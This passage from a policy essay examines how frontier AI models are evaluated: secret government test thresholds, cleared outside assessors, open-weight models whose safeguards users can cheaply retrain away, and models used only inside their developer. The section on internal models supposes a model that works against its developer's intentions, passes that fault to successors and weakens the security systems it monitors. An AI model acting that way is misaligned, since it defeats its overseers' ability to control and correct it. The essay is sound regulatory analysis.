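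The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for the decision, and that officials have to share the results with the developer only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees with the designation would therefore have little evidence to challenge it. The order also doesn't solve the circular problem, because the process depends on a developer choosing to ask about its model.

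The rest of the framework is also secret. When officials finished it in August, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

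The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and criminals could learn from them. It could still publish the threshold, just as a driving examiner can tell candidates which skills the test covers and how many mistakes they may make without telling them the route.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres take no money from the developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and money, but it would let outside experts check the benchmark without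 publishing it.

A secret threshold does limited harm while the review is voluntary. If Congress made the review compulsory, companies could face penalties under a rule they weren't allowed to read. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials had applied the same threshold to companies they favored and companies they didn't.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The EU makes no exception for these open-weight models if they pose systemic risk, even when the licence is free and open-source. But they need a different test, because a user can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, usually for a small fraction of the original training cost. The safeguards' resistance to attack therefore matters less. Testers should instead measure what the model can do without safeguards, and what it can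 do after some extra training on biology or hacking.

Once a model's weights are public, people who modify it may have no duty to test it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, someone could use up to 10^25 more to remove every safeguard, then publish the result without having to test it.

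Company-based regulation has the same weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. Restrictions on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, which would help whether or not a law had covered the model in time.

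For models that the law covers, it makes sense to run the full test before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The law could require this for any model above the crude threshold whose weights the developer plans to publish, whatever the screen found. The test would cost $5 million, which would hurt a small laboratory far more than a large company, so the government might have to pay. The requirement also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing an untested model from a country with no such rule.

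### Models that never leave the company

A threshold based on the number of outside users would never apply to a model that only its developer's staff use. The EU's rules cover internal use if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A model used only to help design its successor might meet neither condition. It could still be dangerous, because a model that works against its developer's intentions could pass that fault on to the models it helps build, or weaken the security systems it is supposed to monitor.

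Compute and research spending are better triggers here, since they apply whether or not the company sells the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give a first notice when they commit the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training, and a fuller one when training ends. A regulator could use the first notice to book evaluators to run the screen before the developer connects the finished model to its own code and networks. Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to this, since it would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment.

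A duty to test internal models is harder to enforce because customers and independent researchers never see them. Officials would depend on computing records, company accounts and employees willing to report an undeclared model. The duty could slow research as well as sales, since a developer may train many experimental versions that it soon discards. It could therefore begin when a version gets real power inside the company, such as permission to change the code of other models or run for days without supervision.
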